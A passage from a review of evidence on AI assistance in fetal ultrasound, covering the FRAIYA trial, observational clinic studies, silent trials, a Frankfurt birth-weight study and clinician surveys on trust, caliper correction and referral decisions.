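In these figures a fetus counts as flagged if either the sonographer or the reviewer thought the heart abnormal, and "uncertain" counts as normal. Second review with clips found most of the defects that the manual scan had missed, but it raised false alarms from about 8% to 23% of normal hearts. Day and colleagues say this is probably too many for current services. Review could not reduce false alarms under this rule, because a reviewer could not cancel a sonographer's referral. It also takes nearly four minutes of a specialist's time, about as much as the live tool might save a sonographer in a routine scan.

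### FRAIYA, a trial in routine care

A much larger English trial, FRAIYA, combines live AI assistance with a second review of the scan. It opened to participants on 8 April 2026 and aims to recruit 9,566 women at five hospitals in London, Liverpool and Kent, according to ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026). The women are attending a routine anomaly scan, are carrying a single fetus with no known abnormality, and are not receiving high-risk care. A tablet app allocates each woman to a standard scan or to one with FraiyaScan, the live tool. Women in the AI group also get a second review of their scan with FraiyaDetect, which uses AI to look for disease. According to the public summary, an expert takes part in this review.

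The two main outcomes are the length of the scan and the proportion of congenital abnormalities it detects, checked against specialist diagnosis or the baby's condition after birth. The researchers will also count referrals, repeat scans and how many referred fetuses have an abnormality. They added these outcomes to the registration in June 2026, two months after recruitment began. They will use questionnaires and interviews to ask women and staff how acceptable the tools are. Some of the staff work for the industry partner, and their views will need to be analysed separately.

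FRAIYA should establish how much time live assistance saves in a real clinic. Scan durations will come from the machine's records, and sonographers in the comparison group will scan as they normally do rather than measuring everything three times. But this figure will exclude time spent on second review, so it won't show whether the hospital saves work overall. The counts of referrals and repeat scans should also show whether the false suspicions in PROMETHEUS were a coincidence.

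This design is less well suited to explaining a change in detection. Every woman in the AI group gets both tools, so if her sonographer and the reviewer together find more abnormalities, the final detection rate will not show which of them was responsible. Comparing the sonographer's first report with the result of the review could help, if the researchers record both. In *Impact of AI Support on Completion of Fetal Cardiac Screening*, Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues (2026) separated two similar functions by introducing them one at a time. Their American centre first gave sonographers a live check of whether the heart views were complete, and later added warnings of suspicious findings. But they compared successive periods without randomising anyone, so other changes at the centre could have affected the results.

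Even 9,566 women may be too few to show whether AI improves detection of CHD. With CHD in about one fetus in 100, each group would include around 48 affected fetuses. If sonographers detect half of them without AI, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 20 percentage points in each direction, which is no more precise than PROMETHEUS. FRAIYA counts all abnormalities together, which will make its overall result more precise. Its heart result will still be more relevant than that of PROMETHEUS, because it will come from fetuses seen at screening, including some whose defects nobody has yet noticed.

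The registered outcomes do not include cognitive load or the quality of saved images. Poor image quality was the largest drawback in PROMETHEUS, and it may go unmeasured here unless it leads to more repeat scans. The outcomes also do not include how sonographers use the time they save, although the interviews could cover this.

Reza Razavi, who leads the trial, is a co-founder and shareholder of Fraiya. King's College London announced in March 2025 that the company was already rolling the tool out more widely, over a year before women could join the trial. The registered completion date is 30 June 2027, but recruitment may continue until 5 April 2027 and each woman's follow-up lasts 26 weeks. The last babies will not reach the six-week check until about October, so the full results are unlikely before late 2027.

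## Observation of AI tools in clinics

Until the results of FRAIYA are available, most evidence from clinics comes from studies without randomisation. In some, researchers put a tool beside a scanner and watch people use it. In others, they record ordinary scans and run the software on them afterwards. Most of these studies are small or never show the AI's output to the person scanning, but they include the task of finding the image, which reader studies leave out.

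### How sonographers scan without AI

The PULSE project (Perception Ultrasound by Learning Sonographer Experience) has recorded routine scans at an Oxford hospital since May 2018. *Transforming obstetric ultrasound into data science* (Drukker, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes the equipment. An eye tracker below the monitor records where the sonographer looks on the screen, and a motion sensor on the probe tracks her hand. Two microphones pick up speech, and a computer saves the whole video. The sonographers scan as usual, and nothing on the screen shows that the eye tracker is running.

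Drukker and colleagues analysed 341 anomaly scans, which took 36 minutes on average, nearly twice the 19.6 minutes that the London group recorded for routine scans at one hospital. Sonographers in the Drukker study spent 21.5% of the time on the heart and chest and 11.4% on the head and brain. In one 44-minute scan that the researchers chose as representative, the picture was live for 77% of the time and probably frozen for the remaining ten minutes or so. This is only one scan, but it suggests that a tool like the one in PROMETHEUS could save more time in Oxford than in London, because the two hospitals scan differently.

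Ultrasound machines continuously show an estimate of how much the beam could heat tissue, and guidelines call for sonographers to monitor it. The eye tracking also showed that they looked at it in only 27 of 637 routine scans (4.2%). No harm followed, because the machine's preset limits kept the values within the recommended range. An AI confidence score in the corner of the screen might get as little attention, although sonographers would have more reason to look at a number about the image they were examining.

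In 272 third-trimester growth scans, sonographers looked at the displayed value during more than 90% of measurements of the head, abdomen and femur. Drukker and colleagues report that seeing the value led sonographers to move the calipers towards the measurement they expected for the fetus's age. Manual biometry is therefore not a neutral standard for judging automatic biometry. A sonographer who edits the AI's calipers may be correcting a mistake or moving an accurate but unexpected measurement towards normal. The second kind of edit matters most when the fetus really is too small.

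All of these recordings show sonographers working without AI assistance. *Gaze-Probe Joint Guidance with Multi-task Learning in Obstetric Ultrasound Scanning* used 551 of the PULSE scans to develop AI software that guides the probe. The equipment used for the recordings could also show whether a sonographer with a progress bar beside her spends less time looking at the heart, a question PROMETHEUS left open. The two Danish studies below did not track eye movements.

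### A model connected to a hospital scanner

Hospitals often don't allow researchers to install experimental software on a medical device. In *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024) got around this at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen by taking only the video signal from the ultrasound machine.

1. An HDMI cable carried the picture to a converter box, which a small computer treated as a webcam.
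2. The computer ran the model on the latest frame.
3. A wireless router sent the result to a tablet next to the scanner.

The model looks for the three standard planes used in biometry (head, abdomen and femur). Its explanations consist of named features, such as which landmarks are visible or missing.

The mini PC took an average of 1.23 seconds to process each frame. A workstation with a graphics processor took 0.31 seconds, but the researchers chose the mini PC to comply with the hospital's safety requirements. If the video ran at 30 frames per second, as in the PULSE recordings, the model would assess only about one frame in 37. Someone moving the probe at normal speed could pass through a good plane without the tool reacting.

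Six senior medical students, an obstetrician and an experienced sonographer tried scanning with this set-up in place. Two students saw the full explanations, two saw only whether the image was a standard plane, close to one or unknown, and two had no AI. The obstetrician and the sonographer used the tool in separate sessions. The two pregnant women were volunteers in their third trimester.

Almost all participants wanted the results on the ultrasound machine's screen. This is understandable, since looking at a separate tablet means looking away from the image that shows where the probe is. Most still found the separate tablet acceptable for a test. The four students who used AI also asked for a higher frame rate so that they could move the probe faster without the system lagging.

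These four students said the tool helped them tell when they had reached a standard plane, but they had trouble working out which plane they were looking at. They moved the probe blindly until the tablet indicated a standard plane. When it showed that they were close, they didn't know which way to move. Three of the four asked for navigation, especially for the femur, which was the hardest plane to find.

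One of the two students who received explanations found it helpful to see which landmarks were visible, and the other was neutral. Two students without explanations, one of whom had no AI, struggled to identify what was missing from an image. The explanations therefore seem to have addressed a real difficulty, but a smaller one than finding the plane.

Blind searching is also an extreme form of reliance on the tool. A student who waits for the tool to react uses that reaction as the cue to stop, and is unlikely to notice if it reacts to the wrong image.

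The obstetrician used the same tool differently, saving a screenshot whenever an image looked like a standard plane. After the session, the obstetrician reviewed the screenshots alongside the model's output and explanations and picked the best ones for the report. The lag hardly matters when the AI is used as a second check.

The sonographer said the tool's predictions were generally accurate and could help inexperienced users, but tended to trust their own judgement over its feedback. A sonographer who can already find a femur gains little from a tool confirming that they have found it. Wong and colleagues do not report whether the tool was right when the sonographer disregarded it, so the sonographer's preference for their own judgement is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

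Wong and colleagues did not report image quality or the time taken. With eight participants, they could identify problems but not estimate how common those problems are. They had also built the system they were asking about, which may have made the participants' comments kinder. The room and the scanner were real, but the participants had no clinic list and no diagnosis to make.

### From stored images to whole growth scans

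Several of the same researchers tested a modified version of the model on a much larger scale in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They developed it with 9,352 stored images from 17 Danish hospitals, using 7,527 for training and the rest for tuning and testing. The model first outlines the anatomy, then scores properties such as symmetry, magnification and whether the calipers could be placed correctly, and uses those scores to classify the image. The clinician sees the outlines and scores as the explanation.

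The overall accuracy of 96.3% comes from stored images, and it flatters the model. Of the 9,352 images, 6,010 showed something else entirely, such as the placenta or the spine, and the model recognised this category perfectly. If the test set had the same mix, accuracy on the other images would be about 90%. The model was also much less dependable when it declared an image to be a standard plane, which is the verdict that a student searching blindly would act on:

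| Model's verdict | Share of these verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Standard femur plane | 92% |
| Standard abdominal plane | 73% |
| Standard head plane | 57% |

Bashir and colleagues then analysed 100 full-length videos of growth scans at two hospitals, recorded while clinicians scanned without seeing any AI output. For each plane, the software chose the frame in which it had the highest confidence, averaged over ten neighbouring frames to avoid choosing an outlier. Thirty-six expert clinicians compared this frame with the image that the clinician had saved, without knowing which was which. They preferred the clinician's image in 24.5% of comparisons and the AI's in 22.8%, and rated the two as equal in the rest.

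Bashir and colleagues describe the model as on par with clinicians. The experts' other ratings show that this was not a high standard:

| Average share of experts who said the image met the ISUOG criteria | Clinician's image | AI's image |
|---|---|---|
| Femur | 63% | 55% |
| Abdomen | 35% | 40% |
| Head | 23% | 20% |

Only the difference for the femur was statistically significant. More strikingly, few of the head images passed, whether a person or the tool had chosen them. These were growth scans at an average of 33 weeks, when the fetus is large, and the women had a higher average body mass index (28.6) than those in the stored data (23.4). A tool that matches routine practice under these conditions may save work but will not necessarily improve the images.

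Automatic image capture proved harder for fetal hearts. In *AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment*, another Danish project, clinicians compared automatic and manual captures in a prospective test of 192 images. They preferred the manual image in 36.5% of cases and the automatic one in 18.7%. However, the software also saved planes that the protocol did not require, which made the scan record more complete. When image quality was low, the model was less accurate and clinicians agreed less with its feedback.

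### What clinicians thought of the explanations

Two experts checked the growth-scan model's output on 120 images. They agreed with its outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its explanations in 74.2%.

Another 46 clinicians from six hospitals then rated the output for 12 images, and 75.0% of their ratings described the explanations as useful. The clinicians were not scanning when they gave these ratings, so the result does not show whether they could act on the explanations or whether scans would improve. Because participation in this part was voluntary, the raters may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

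Trainees rated explanations as useful 66.7% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the sonographers and fetal medicine specialists. This seems at odds with the Rigshospitalet sonographer's belief that the tool would suit beginners. However, Bashir and colleagues point out that the people who like feedback are not always the ones who benefit from it.

Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when they would most need it. This may be because the model is wrong more often on poor images, as it was in the Danish heart project, or because clinicians can already see that an image is poor and want to know how to get a better one.

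Bashir and colleagues suggest that AI could also measure how well clinicians scan, a use they say they could not have anticipated from stored images alone. The prospective videos showed that the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher for images saved by experts than for those saved by obstetricians and trainees (0.75 against 0.44 for the femur). Measuring this might help with training, but it could also distort how clinicians rely on the software. A sonographer who knows that the software is grading her has a reason to save the image it scores higher, even when she thinks another is better.

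Bashir and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that clinicians could not correct the model's explanations, for instance by telling it that it had misjudged the symmetry of the head. The study also did not test whether the feedback improved anyone's scanning, so although it is described as "prospective", it contains no evidence about reliance.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI analyses scans of current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. Researchers use this design to find out whether a model still works on new patients, including when the fetus is in an awkward position or frames are blurred, before it can influence care. The videos in the growth-scan study served much the same purpose.

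In a silent trial, clinicians do not see the AI's output, so their reports can also be used as an independent check on it. If a clinician sees an AI warning and then reports an abnormality, her report is no longer independent evidence that the AI was right.

A Danish trial (NCT06314178) compares two AI models with the Hadlock formula for estimating fetal weight. According to Tundra Space's *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Standard Ultrasound Methods for Estimating Fetal Weight*, a copy of the registry entry, the trial enrolled 283 women having growth scans between 24 and 42 weeks. Researchers store the images on password-protected removable drives and transfer them to the Technical University of Denmark, where the models analyse them. The researchers will also check whether the models are less accurate for some groups, such as women with a high body mass index or preeclampsia. The entry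 lists the trial as completed in December 2025, and an update in June 2026 gave no results.

This trial cannot reveal practical faults such as the lag at Rigshospitalet, because the analysis takes place later and somewhere else. It is also not designed to test whether clinicians would accept the estimates. It could still contribute indirectly to the study of reliance. In the other Danish weight trial, 308 clinicians will choose between an AI estimate and a Hadlock estimate, and their choices are hard to judge without knowing which estimate is more accurate. If the two trials use the same models, the silent trial could provide that information.

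### A weight estimate that deserved distrust

In *The performance of sonographic antenatal birth weight assessment assisted with artificial intelligence*, Horky, Wasenitz and colleagues (2025) recruited women in Frankfurt who were due to have a planned caesarean within four days, so that the estimates could soon be compared with the baby's actual weight. For each of 300 fetuses, a resident doctor, a senior doctor and the AI built into a GE Voluson E22 scanner separately estimated the birth weight.

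| | Within 10% of birth weight | Average error | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor | 70% | −132 g | 294 g |
| Resident doctor | 62% | −204 g | 325 g |
| AI | 48.3% | −338 g | 606 g |

The AI's figure rose only to 51.3% after adjustment for the weight babies gained between the scan and birth. Horky and colleagues conclude that the method is not valid for estimating weight at term.

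All three estimates used the same Hadlock formula, so the errors came from the measurements. Horky and colleagues report that the software frequently failed to identify the correct measurements, and they show images in which it underestimated the head, abdomen and femur. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the average and spread in the table, only about 36% of the estimates would have been within 10% of the birth weight. The actual share was higher, which suggests that many estimates were reasonable and some were very poor.

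A clinic could subtract a constant error, but it can't correct for occasional large ones without knowing when they happen. Horky and colleagues tested nine characteristics, including the mother's body mass index, twin pregnancy and the position of the fetus, and none predicted whether the AI would be accurate. A sonographer therefore could not rely on being more careful with, say, heavier women, and would have to look at the calipers every time.

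*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, advises sonographers to treat every automatic measurement as preliminary and to confirm that the calipers are on the correct landmarks, because a wrong number can look plausible. These checks would catch many of the Frankfurt errors, but they would take up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

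It would usually be appropriate for a sonographer to refuse to use this software's weight estimates at term, even though a questionnaire might record her as distrustful of AI. The result applies to one product at one hospital in the last weeks of pregnancy, and Horky and colleagues did not study how clinicians would have used the output.

Other software does better. Pokaprakarn, Rittenhouse and colleagues tested a model on 970 visits in the week before delivery (*AI Estimation of Fetal Weight From Ultrasound Sweeps of the Gravid Abdomen*, 2026). Its estimate was within 10% of birth weight in 71% of cases, compared with 63% for conventional biometry. But this model works directly from video sweeps and has no calipers to inspect, so a clinician is less likely to notice a large error than she would be with the Frankfurt software.

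### Commercial tools in routine departments

Hospitals can now buy many of these products, but very little has been published on how often sonographers accept, edit or switch off their output in everyday work, or on how the products affect recalls and referrals. Kumari and Meena (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, also describe evidence from outside controlled research as scarce.

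In an older study cited in *Applications of Advanced Ultrasound Technology in Obstetrics*, a 2021 review, automatic calipers needed no manual adjustment in about two-thirds of head and femur measurements, but more than 80% of abdominal measurements did need it. The review attributes this to the low contrast between the abdomen and the tissue around it, and to the wide variation in the abdomen's shape. Current software may be better. Still, a single editing rate for a product would hide differences between body parts, since the same sonographer might sensibly accept its head measurements and redo the abdominal ones.

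Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues provide the closest look at a disease flag in daily use. They studied a New York centre where sonographers could consult BrightHeart's heart software on a tablet. The software raised false alerts on 38 hearts in seven months, or a little more than one a week for the whole centre. Sonographers could probably tolerate that rate. The researchers do not report what the sonographers did after an alert, how often they opened the tablet, or whether any of the 38 women had an extra appointment because of a false alert.

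The paper also describes strong agreement between the AI's results and the clinical reports. Since the AI was available during the scans, some of that agreement could come from clinicians having seen its output, a problem that a silent trial avoids. At this centre, unlike at most screening clinics, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy reviewed every scan in person. A sonographer in England who sees the same alert usually has to decide alone whether to refer the woman.

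In some studies, clinicians run a commercial AI tool during examinations but don't use its output to make decisions. In *Real-time gestational-age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (2026), certified sonographers ran GE Healthcare's software on a tablet at the beginning and end of each examination. The researchers still took the fetus's age from a sonographer's own measurement of its length. This is a sound way to test accuracy, but the sonographers didn't have to decide whether to accept or reject the software's estimate.

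By far the largest study of routine use is of software that checks image quality. Kumari and Meena describe its deployment in 34 hospitals in Guizhou province, China, where researchers analysed 61,959 examinations over 36 months. The share of first-trimester scans that fully met the standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. The size of the increase suggests that sonographers changed how they scanned or which images they saved. However, training and closer supervision during that time could also have contributed, and the researchers have not shown that the better images led to better diagnoses or healthier babies. Software is fast enough to make checking on this scale practical. The system in *Effectiveness and clinical impact of using deep learning for first-trimester fetal ultrasound* (2025) assesses an image in 0.05 seconds, while experts need more than 20 seconds.

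Usage data are lacking partly because routine scans leave few records. Day and colleagues note that UK sonographers have to archive only a few still images and no video. If a sonographer dismisses an alert or moves a caliper, the saved image will not show what the AI had proposed. Software could log these actions automatically, but the manufacturer or the hospital would have to decide to keep the log and let researchers see it. FRAIYA will at least count referrals and repeat scans.

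Given the PULSE finding on calipers, a high rate of edits in an editing log could mean either that the software is poor or that sonographers are adjusting its measurements towards what they expected. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the original and edited measurements with something independent, such as birth weight.

### Observation compared with experiments

Wong and colleagues cite an AI system for diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity and specificity above 90% in the laboratory. In clinics, it rejected 21% of images as too poor in quality to grade, although human readers found them acceptable, and these rejections caused delays. Researchers would not detect such a fault in an experiment that starts with a set of usable images. They also would not have predicted from such an experiment that medical students would search blindly or that an obstetrician would save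 up screenshots to check later.

An observer in a clinic usually doesn't know the right answer when a sonographer overrules the AI. People may also behave differently when the developers are standing beside them. PULSE reduces this second problem by recording routine work over years, whereas the participants at Rigshospitalet knew the session was for trying out the tool.

Rare defects are even harder to observe in clinics. The New York centre saw four severe heart defects in its 1,253 scans. At that rate, researchers would need about 31,000 scans to watch sonographers respond to alerts on 100 affected hearts, which would take the centre almost 15 years. For a reader study, researchers can assemble scans of 100 affected hearts in an afternoon. A national screening programme could also gather enough cases quickly if hospitals logged each alert and the sonographer's response, since sonographers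 in England perform 31,000 anomaly scans in about three weeks.

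## Surveys and interviews with clinicians

Hospitals rarely record what sonographers do with an AI output, but researchers can ask sonographers what they think of the software and how they expect to use it. The answers are evidence of whether sonographers trust the software and what they expect, rather than how much they rely on it. They can also help explain actions that a computer log would record without a reason, such as moving a caliper that the software has just placed.

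### What Dutch clinicians expect

The most relevant survey was conducted in the Netherlands between March and August 2024. *Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026), by Smit, Lap and colleagues, reports the opinions of 151 clinicians who perform anomaly scans. Nearly half were midwives or sonographers doing standard scans in midwifery practices. Most of the others were doctors in university hospitals, which examine women whose fetuses have a higher risk of abnormalities. Half of the respondents had more than 15 years' experience.

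| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Using AI in fetal ultrasound is acceptable | 87% |
| The sonographer should make the final decision | 86% |
| AI can monitor whether a scan is complete and correct | 73% |
| AI will improve detection of abnormalities | 70% |
| AI can shorten the scan | 56% |
| AI will reduce the overall workload | 39% |
| A second look by another person would be beneficial | 17% |
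| Worried about outside manipulation of the software | 12% |
| Worried about the security of patient data | 10% |

Of the respondents, 56% expected shorter scans and 39% expected less work, so at least one in six expected shorter scans but not less work. The survey had no question about the reason. These respondents may have expected managers to fill the time with more appointments, or expected to spend it checking the software's output. PROMETHEUS found that AI shortened scans, but it could not show how this would affect a clinic's total workload.

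About 62% of respondents already used AI at work, almost always for automatic biometry. A few mentioned software that labels planes or checks completeness, and one used a tool that captures heart planes during the scan. Most AI users therefore had experience accepting or moving calipers, but the 70% who expected better detection were predicting the effect of tools that flag disease, which hardly any of them had tried.

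The 87% acceptance figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. Smit and colleagues recruited by mail, on social media and at a national ultrasound symposium, and acknowledge that people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Another 54 people answered the background questions and then stopped. If all of them found AI unacceptable, acceptance would still be 64%. The views of people who ignored the invitation are unknown.

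Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that AI could monitor completeness (80% against 68%) and to worry about manipulation of the software (16% against 7%). These differences may not be real, because 22 statements and three ways of grouping the respondents allow up to 66 comparisons, of which about three would look statistically significant by chance.

Smit and colleagues suggest that many respondents may already value AI more than a colleague as a second opinion, since 70% expected AI to improve detection and only 17% saw a benefit in a second look by another person. But the two statements are not equivalent, because a clinician may think a colleague's review would find more defects and still not want the delay or the feeling of being watched. Only 44% disagreed with a more direct statement, that a second opinion should come from a sonographer and not from AI.

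Clinicians may also underestimate human review. Heart specialists who watched video clips from PROMETHEUS found most of the defects that the manual scans had missed, but the Dutch respondents were probably imagining an ordinary colleague as the reviewer.

### Why clinicians correct the calipers

Sixty-six respondents wrote in free-text comments that they often had to adjust calipers placed by the software. Smit and colleagues give this as 65% of AI users, which would require 101 users. Elsewhere they count 94, which matches their figure of 62% of all respondents using AI. If 94 is correct, the share is 70%. The survey did not ask about caliper adjustment directly, so other users may have had the same trouble without mentioning it.

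The obvious explanation is that the software often misplaces the calipers, as some products do, including the software tested in Frankfurt.

Smit and colleagues favour a different explanation, that sonographers adjust the calipers to feel in control. They report a frequent "need" for adjustment in their results, but in their discussion they call it an "urge" that may be "more psychologically driven than actually needed". They point out that 86% of respondents wanted to make the final decision. They also cite a trial of adult heart scans by He and colleagues (2023), in which physicians did not know whether a sonographer or an AI tool had made the first measurement. The physicians adjusted the AI's measurements in 16.8% of cases, less often than they adjusted the sonographers'.

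Neither argument is strong. Almost everyone wanted to make the final decision, so that preference can't explain why some AI users complained about calipers and others did not. Smit and colleagues would need to show that the users who most wanted control also complained most. The trial by He and colleagues suggests that physicians were mostly happy with one tool's measurements of adult hearts, but it doesn't show how accurately other software places calipers on a fetal abdomen.

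However, blinding would be a good way to test the idea. Researchers could show sonographers frozen images with the calipers already in place, telling a randomly chosen half of the sonographers that software had placed the calipers and the rest that a colleague had. If sonographers moved the same calipers more often when they believed software had placed them, the calipers' position could not be the only reason.

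Logs of the original and corrected measurements could also help, if an expert measured the same images without seeing either value. If sonographers are correcting real mistakes, the corrected value should usually be closer to the expert's, and the largest changes should be on the images where the software did worst. If they mainly want control, there should be many small changes, even on clear images, with little gain in accuracy. Changes towards the expected size, as in the PULSE recordings, could be large and still make the measurement worse.

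The reason sonographers correct the software's calipers matters to a clinic deciding what to buy. More accurate software should reduce corrections if sonographers make them because the calipers are wrong. If sonographers want control, they may keep adjusting even accurate calipers, and the clinic will save less time than it expected.

### When the sonographer can't see what the AI has flagged

A sonographer who moves a caliper placed by AI can usually see what is wrong with it. An AI disease flag is harder to deal with if she looks at the heart again and it still seems normal. Respondents in the study by Smit and colleagues disagreed about whether they would struggle to refer a woman in this situation, and about whether AI would reduce referrals or make them more appropriate.

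In an earlier Dutch study, *Decision‐Making in the Referral Process of Sonographers in Primary Care Screening Centers* (2016), Oosterhuis and colleagues examined sonographers' referral decisions. According to Smit and colleagues, the study found that the strongest reason to refer was seeing an abnormal image repeatedly. Sonographers wanted a clear abnormal image, and considered uncertainty enough reason to refer in fewer than half of cases. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggested that this might be one reason heart defects are missed, because a subtle defect can be hard to show more than once in the same scan.

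A sonographer who applies this rule to an AI flag will refer the patient only after finding the abnormality herself. The flag then prompts her to look again, which may be enough for some defects, but it doesn't help if the software is right and she still can't see the abnormality.

In *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?* (2020), van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues studied 114 children in the northwest of the Netherlands who were born with a severe heart defect and no other abnormality. Sonographers had missed 58 of the defects at the anomaly scan. Two experts examined the saved images, which were available for 45 of the missed cases.

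| What the experts found in the saved images | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Inadequate images, defect not clearly visible | 22 (49%) |
| Defect visible but not recognised | 14 (31%) |
| Adequate images, defect not visible | 9 (20%) |

Disease flags could help most with the 14 visible defects. Seven of these were coarctations, a narrowing of the aorta whose signs before birth can be as slight as a difference in size between the two sides of the heart. A sonographer might well recheck such a heart after a flag and still think it normal. For the 22 defects with inadequate images, a tool that checks image quality would probably be more useful. The last nine may have been impossible for either a sonographer or software to detect at that stage.

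The share of visible defects may be somewhat too high, because a slight asymmetry is easier to find when you know that something is wrong. The experts did not know which defects the sonographers had missed, but all the images came from affected children, and van Nisselrooij and colleagues acknowledge that this made it difficult to hide that a defect was present.

A simple calculation shows why it would be reasonable to dismiss a flag without a visible cause, and also why it could be costly. In the American practice where BrightHeart's software raised about 19 false alarms for each severe defect, about one flag in 20 was right. Suppose that a sonographer who looks again recognises 70% of the real defects and wrongly sees a problem in 5% of the normal hearts. These two percentages are invented. Out of 20 flagged hearts, those that still look normal to her are:

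- real defects = 1 × 0.30 = 0.3
- normal hearts = 19 × 0.95 = 18.05

The probability of a severe defect is then 0.3 ÷ 18.35, or about one in 60. If she dismissed all of these flags, she would be right nearly every time, but she would miss 30% of the defects that the software had found. One in 60 is still about six times the rate of severe defects among examinations in that practice.

Whether a risk of one in 60 justifies a referral depends on how many women the specialists can see and how much harm a false alarm does. A screening programme can decide this better than a sonographer can during a scan. The programme could, for example, require a colleague to check any flagged heart scan that the first sonographer considers normal. Most of the Dutch respondents disagreed that more than one person should review ultrasound results, but they might accept a second review for a small number of flagged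 scans.

Smit and colleagues also raise the possibility that a flag could persuade an already hesitant sonographer to refer a patient. Software may change referrals most in these cases, since many sonographers do not treat their own uncertainty as enough reason to refer. The result would be more detected defects, more false alarms or both, and a survey can't predict the balance.

### What would earn gynaecologists' trust

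Interviews let clinicians explain the conditions behind their general approval of AI. For *What is the future of artificial intelligence in obstetrics?* (2023), Fischer, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 13 Dutch gynaecologists between November 2022 and February 2023 about hypothetical situations in which an AI model was already in use. The gynaecologists hoped that AI would save time and recognise patterns too complex for a person. To trust it, they wanted validation, an explanation of its predictions and good personal experience with it.

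Fischer and colleagues describe two paradoxes in these answers. The first is that the gynaecologists expected AI to be useful because it would surpass human abilities, but also wanted to understand which factors it used and how these affected the prediction. The more a model depends on patterns that no clinician can recognise, the harder it is to understand. But the two are sometimes compatible, because a doctor can understand a good reason she would not have thought of herself.

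The second paradox is that the clinicians liked the idea of a model that considers many factors, yet thought that only humans should consider some aspects of a patient's situation. If a doctor overrides the AI because of something the model was never meant to consider, a study that measures reliance only by comparing her decision with the AI's output could classify the override as algorithm aversion, even though it may not be.

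Personal experience is also a poor way to learn whether software detects rare defects. The sonographers in the study by van Nisselrooij and colleagues performed about 340 to 410 anomaly scans a year on average. At the rate of severe heart defects in the New York centre that used BrightHeart's software, each of them would scan about one affected fetus a year. A sonographer could use a tool for several years and learn a great deal about its false alarms but almost nothing about how many defects it misses. Fischer and colleagues say randomised trials and guidelines can also build trust, and for rare defects they are a much better basis for it than personal experience.

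In *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024) studied what clinicians want to know about AI and when. They worked with 15 gynaecologists in the Netherlands and the UK, using a model that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans as the example. Most participants were very interested in AI but had little experience of it. When describing how it works, most either said they did not know or used phrases such as "magic" and "no human errors".

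Ten of the gynaecologists attended a workshop in Amsterdam. In small teams, they sorted 28 cards, each with a recommendation from research on explainable AI, into categories of their own. They then arranged the categories on a wall by how important the information was and when a clinician should receive it. Schor and colleagues also interviewed six gynaecologists, one of whom had been at the workshop, and asked them to criticise the arrangement.

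The participants ranked the reasons for using the tool above everything else, including how the model works. They wanted to know why it would help their patients and what to expect from it before it was introduced. They also added their own categories for evidence of added value, side effects and patient outcomes. Two of the four teams put 11 of the 28 recommendations in a "less relevant" pile, and both teams' piles included the advice to explain AI with metaphors and to combine several explanations into one.

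This seems to conflict with the interviews by Fischer and colleagues, in which trust required an explanation of the prediction. The difference may come from the method, because a clinician could ask for every kind of information in an interview but had to rank the kinds on the wall. The findings fit the comment by a participant in the gestational age experiment who thought explanations were unnecessary if the algorithm was proven to be accurate.

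Schor and colleagues found that new and experienced users wanted different things. One gynaecologist imagined a screen that gave plenty of background information at first and reduced it to a small question mark after about ten uses. This would keep the screen clear, but ten uses are too few to judge a tool. If the software is wrong in one case out of 20, about 60% of users would see no mistakes in their first ten cases (0.95 to the power of 10) and would lose the background information before they had seen the tool fail.

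Because the example was ovarian cancer, these preferences apply only partly to pregnancy scans. A sonographer scanning a moving fetus has less time to read about a model's reasoning than a surgeon planning an operation from a stored CT scan. The wish to see evidence before the tool is introduced probably transfers better, since it doesn't depend on how clinicians work during the examination. The Danish trial, in which half of the clinicians learn beforehand how well a weight model performs, will show whether this changes which estimate they prefer.

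Clinicians gave similar answers about AI that interprets fetal heart-rate monitoring in labour. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England, none of whom used the tool as part of the study. They saw themselves as responsible for the decision, and one obstetrician said that "the computer told me it's okay" would not be a defence in court. They cared little whether a company or a university had developed the software, but wanted to examine the evidence themselves and learn when the software did not work. Dlugatch and colleagues question how well people without expertise in AI can judge that evidence, and whether clinicians will keep the same attitude once they use the tool.

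### Other countries and hands-on users

The Dutch survey covered abnormality detection, which is not the main concern everywhere. *A survey of obstetric ultrasound uses and priorities* reports the highest priorities for obstetric ultrasound among clinicians in low- and middle-income countries.

| Named as a highest priority | Nurses and midwives (75) | Obstetricians (43) | Specialists in high-risk pregnancy (13) |
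|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age | 81% | 72% | 62% |
| Whether the fetus is alive | 72% | 67% | 39% |
| Position of the fetus | 65% | 28% | 23% |
| Fetal abnormalities | 9% | 26% | 62% |

Nurses and midwives in these countries might have more use for a tool that estimates gestational age from blind sweeps than for one that flags heart defects. The professions also differed more than the Dutch groups did, so an average for all "clinicians" would hide what each group needs. But there were only 13 specialists, so two or three different answers would change their percentages considerably.

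*Artificial Intelligence in Midwifery*, a review that includes midwives' views, found optimism about the future but no specific examples of AI in practice, even in the more recent studies. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch survey, in which most respondents already used automatic biometry. Midwives may use such measurements without thinking of them as AI. If so, their answers to questions like "Do you use AI?" will depend partly on whether the questionnaire gives examples.

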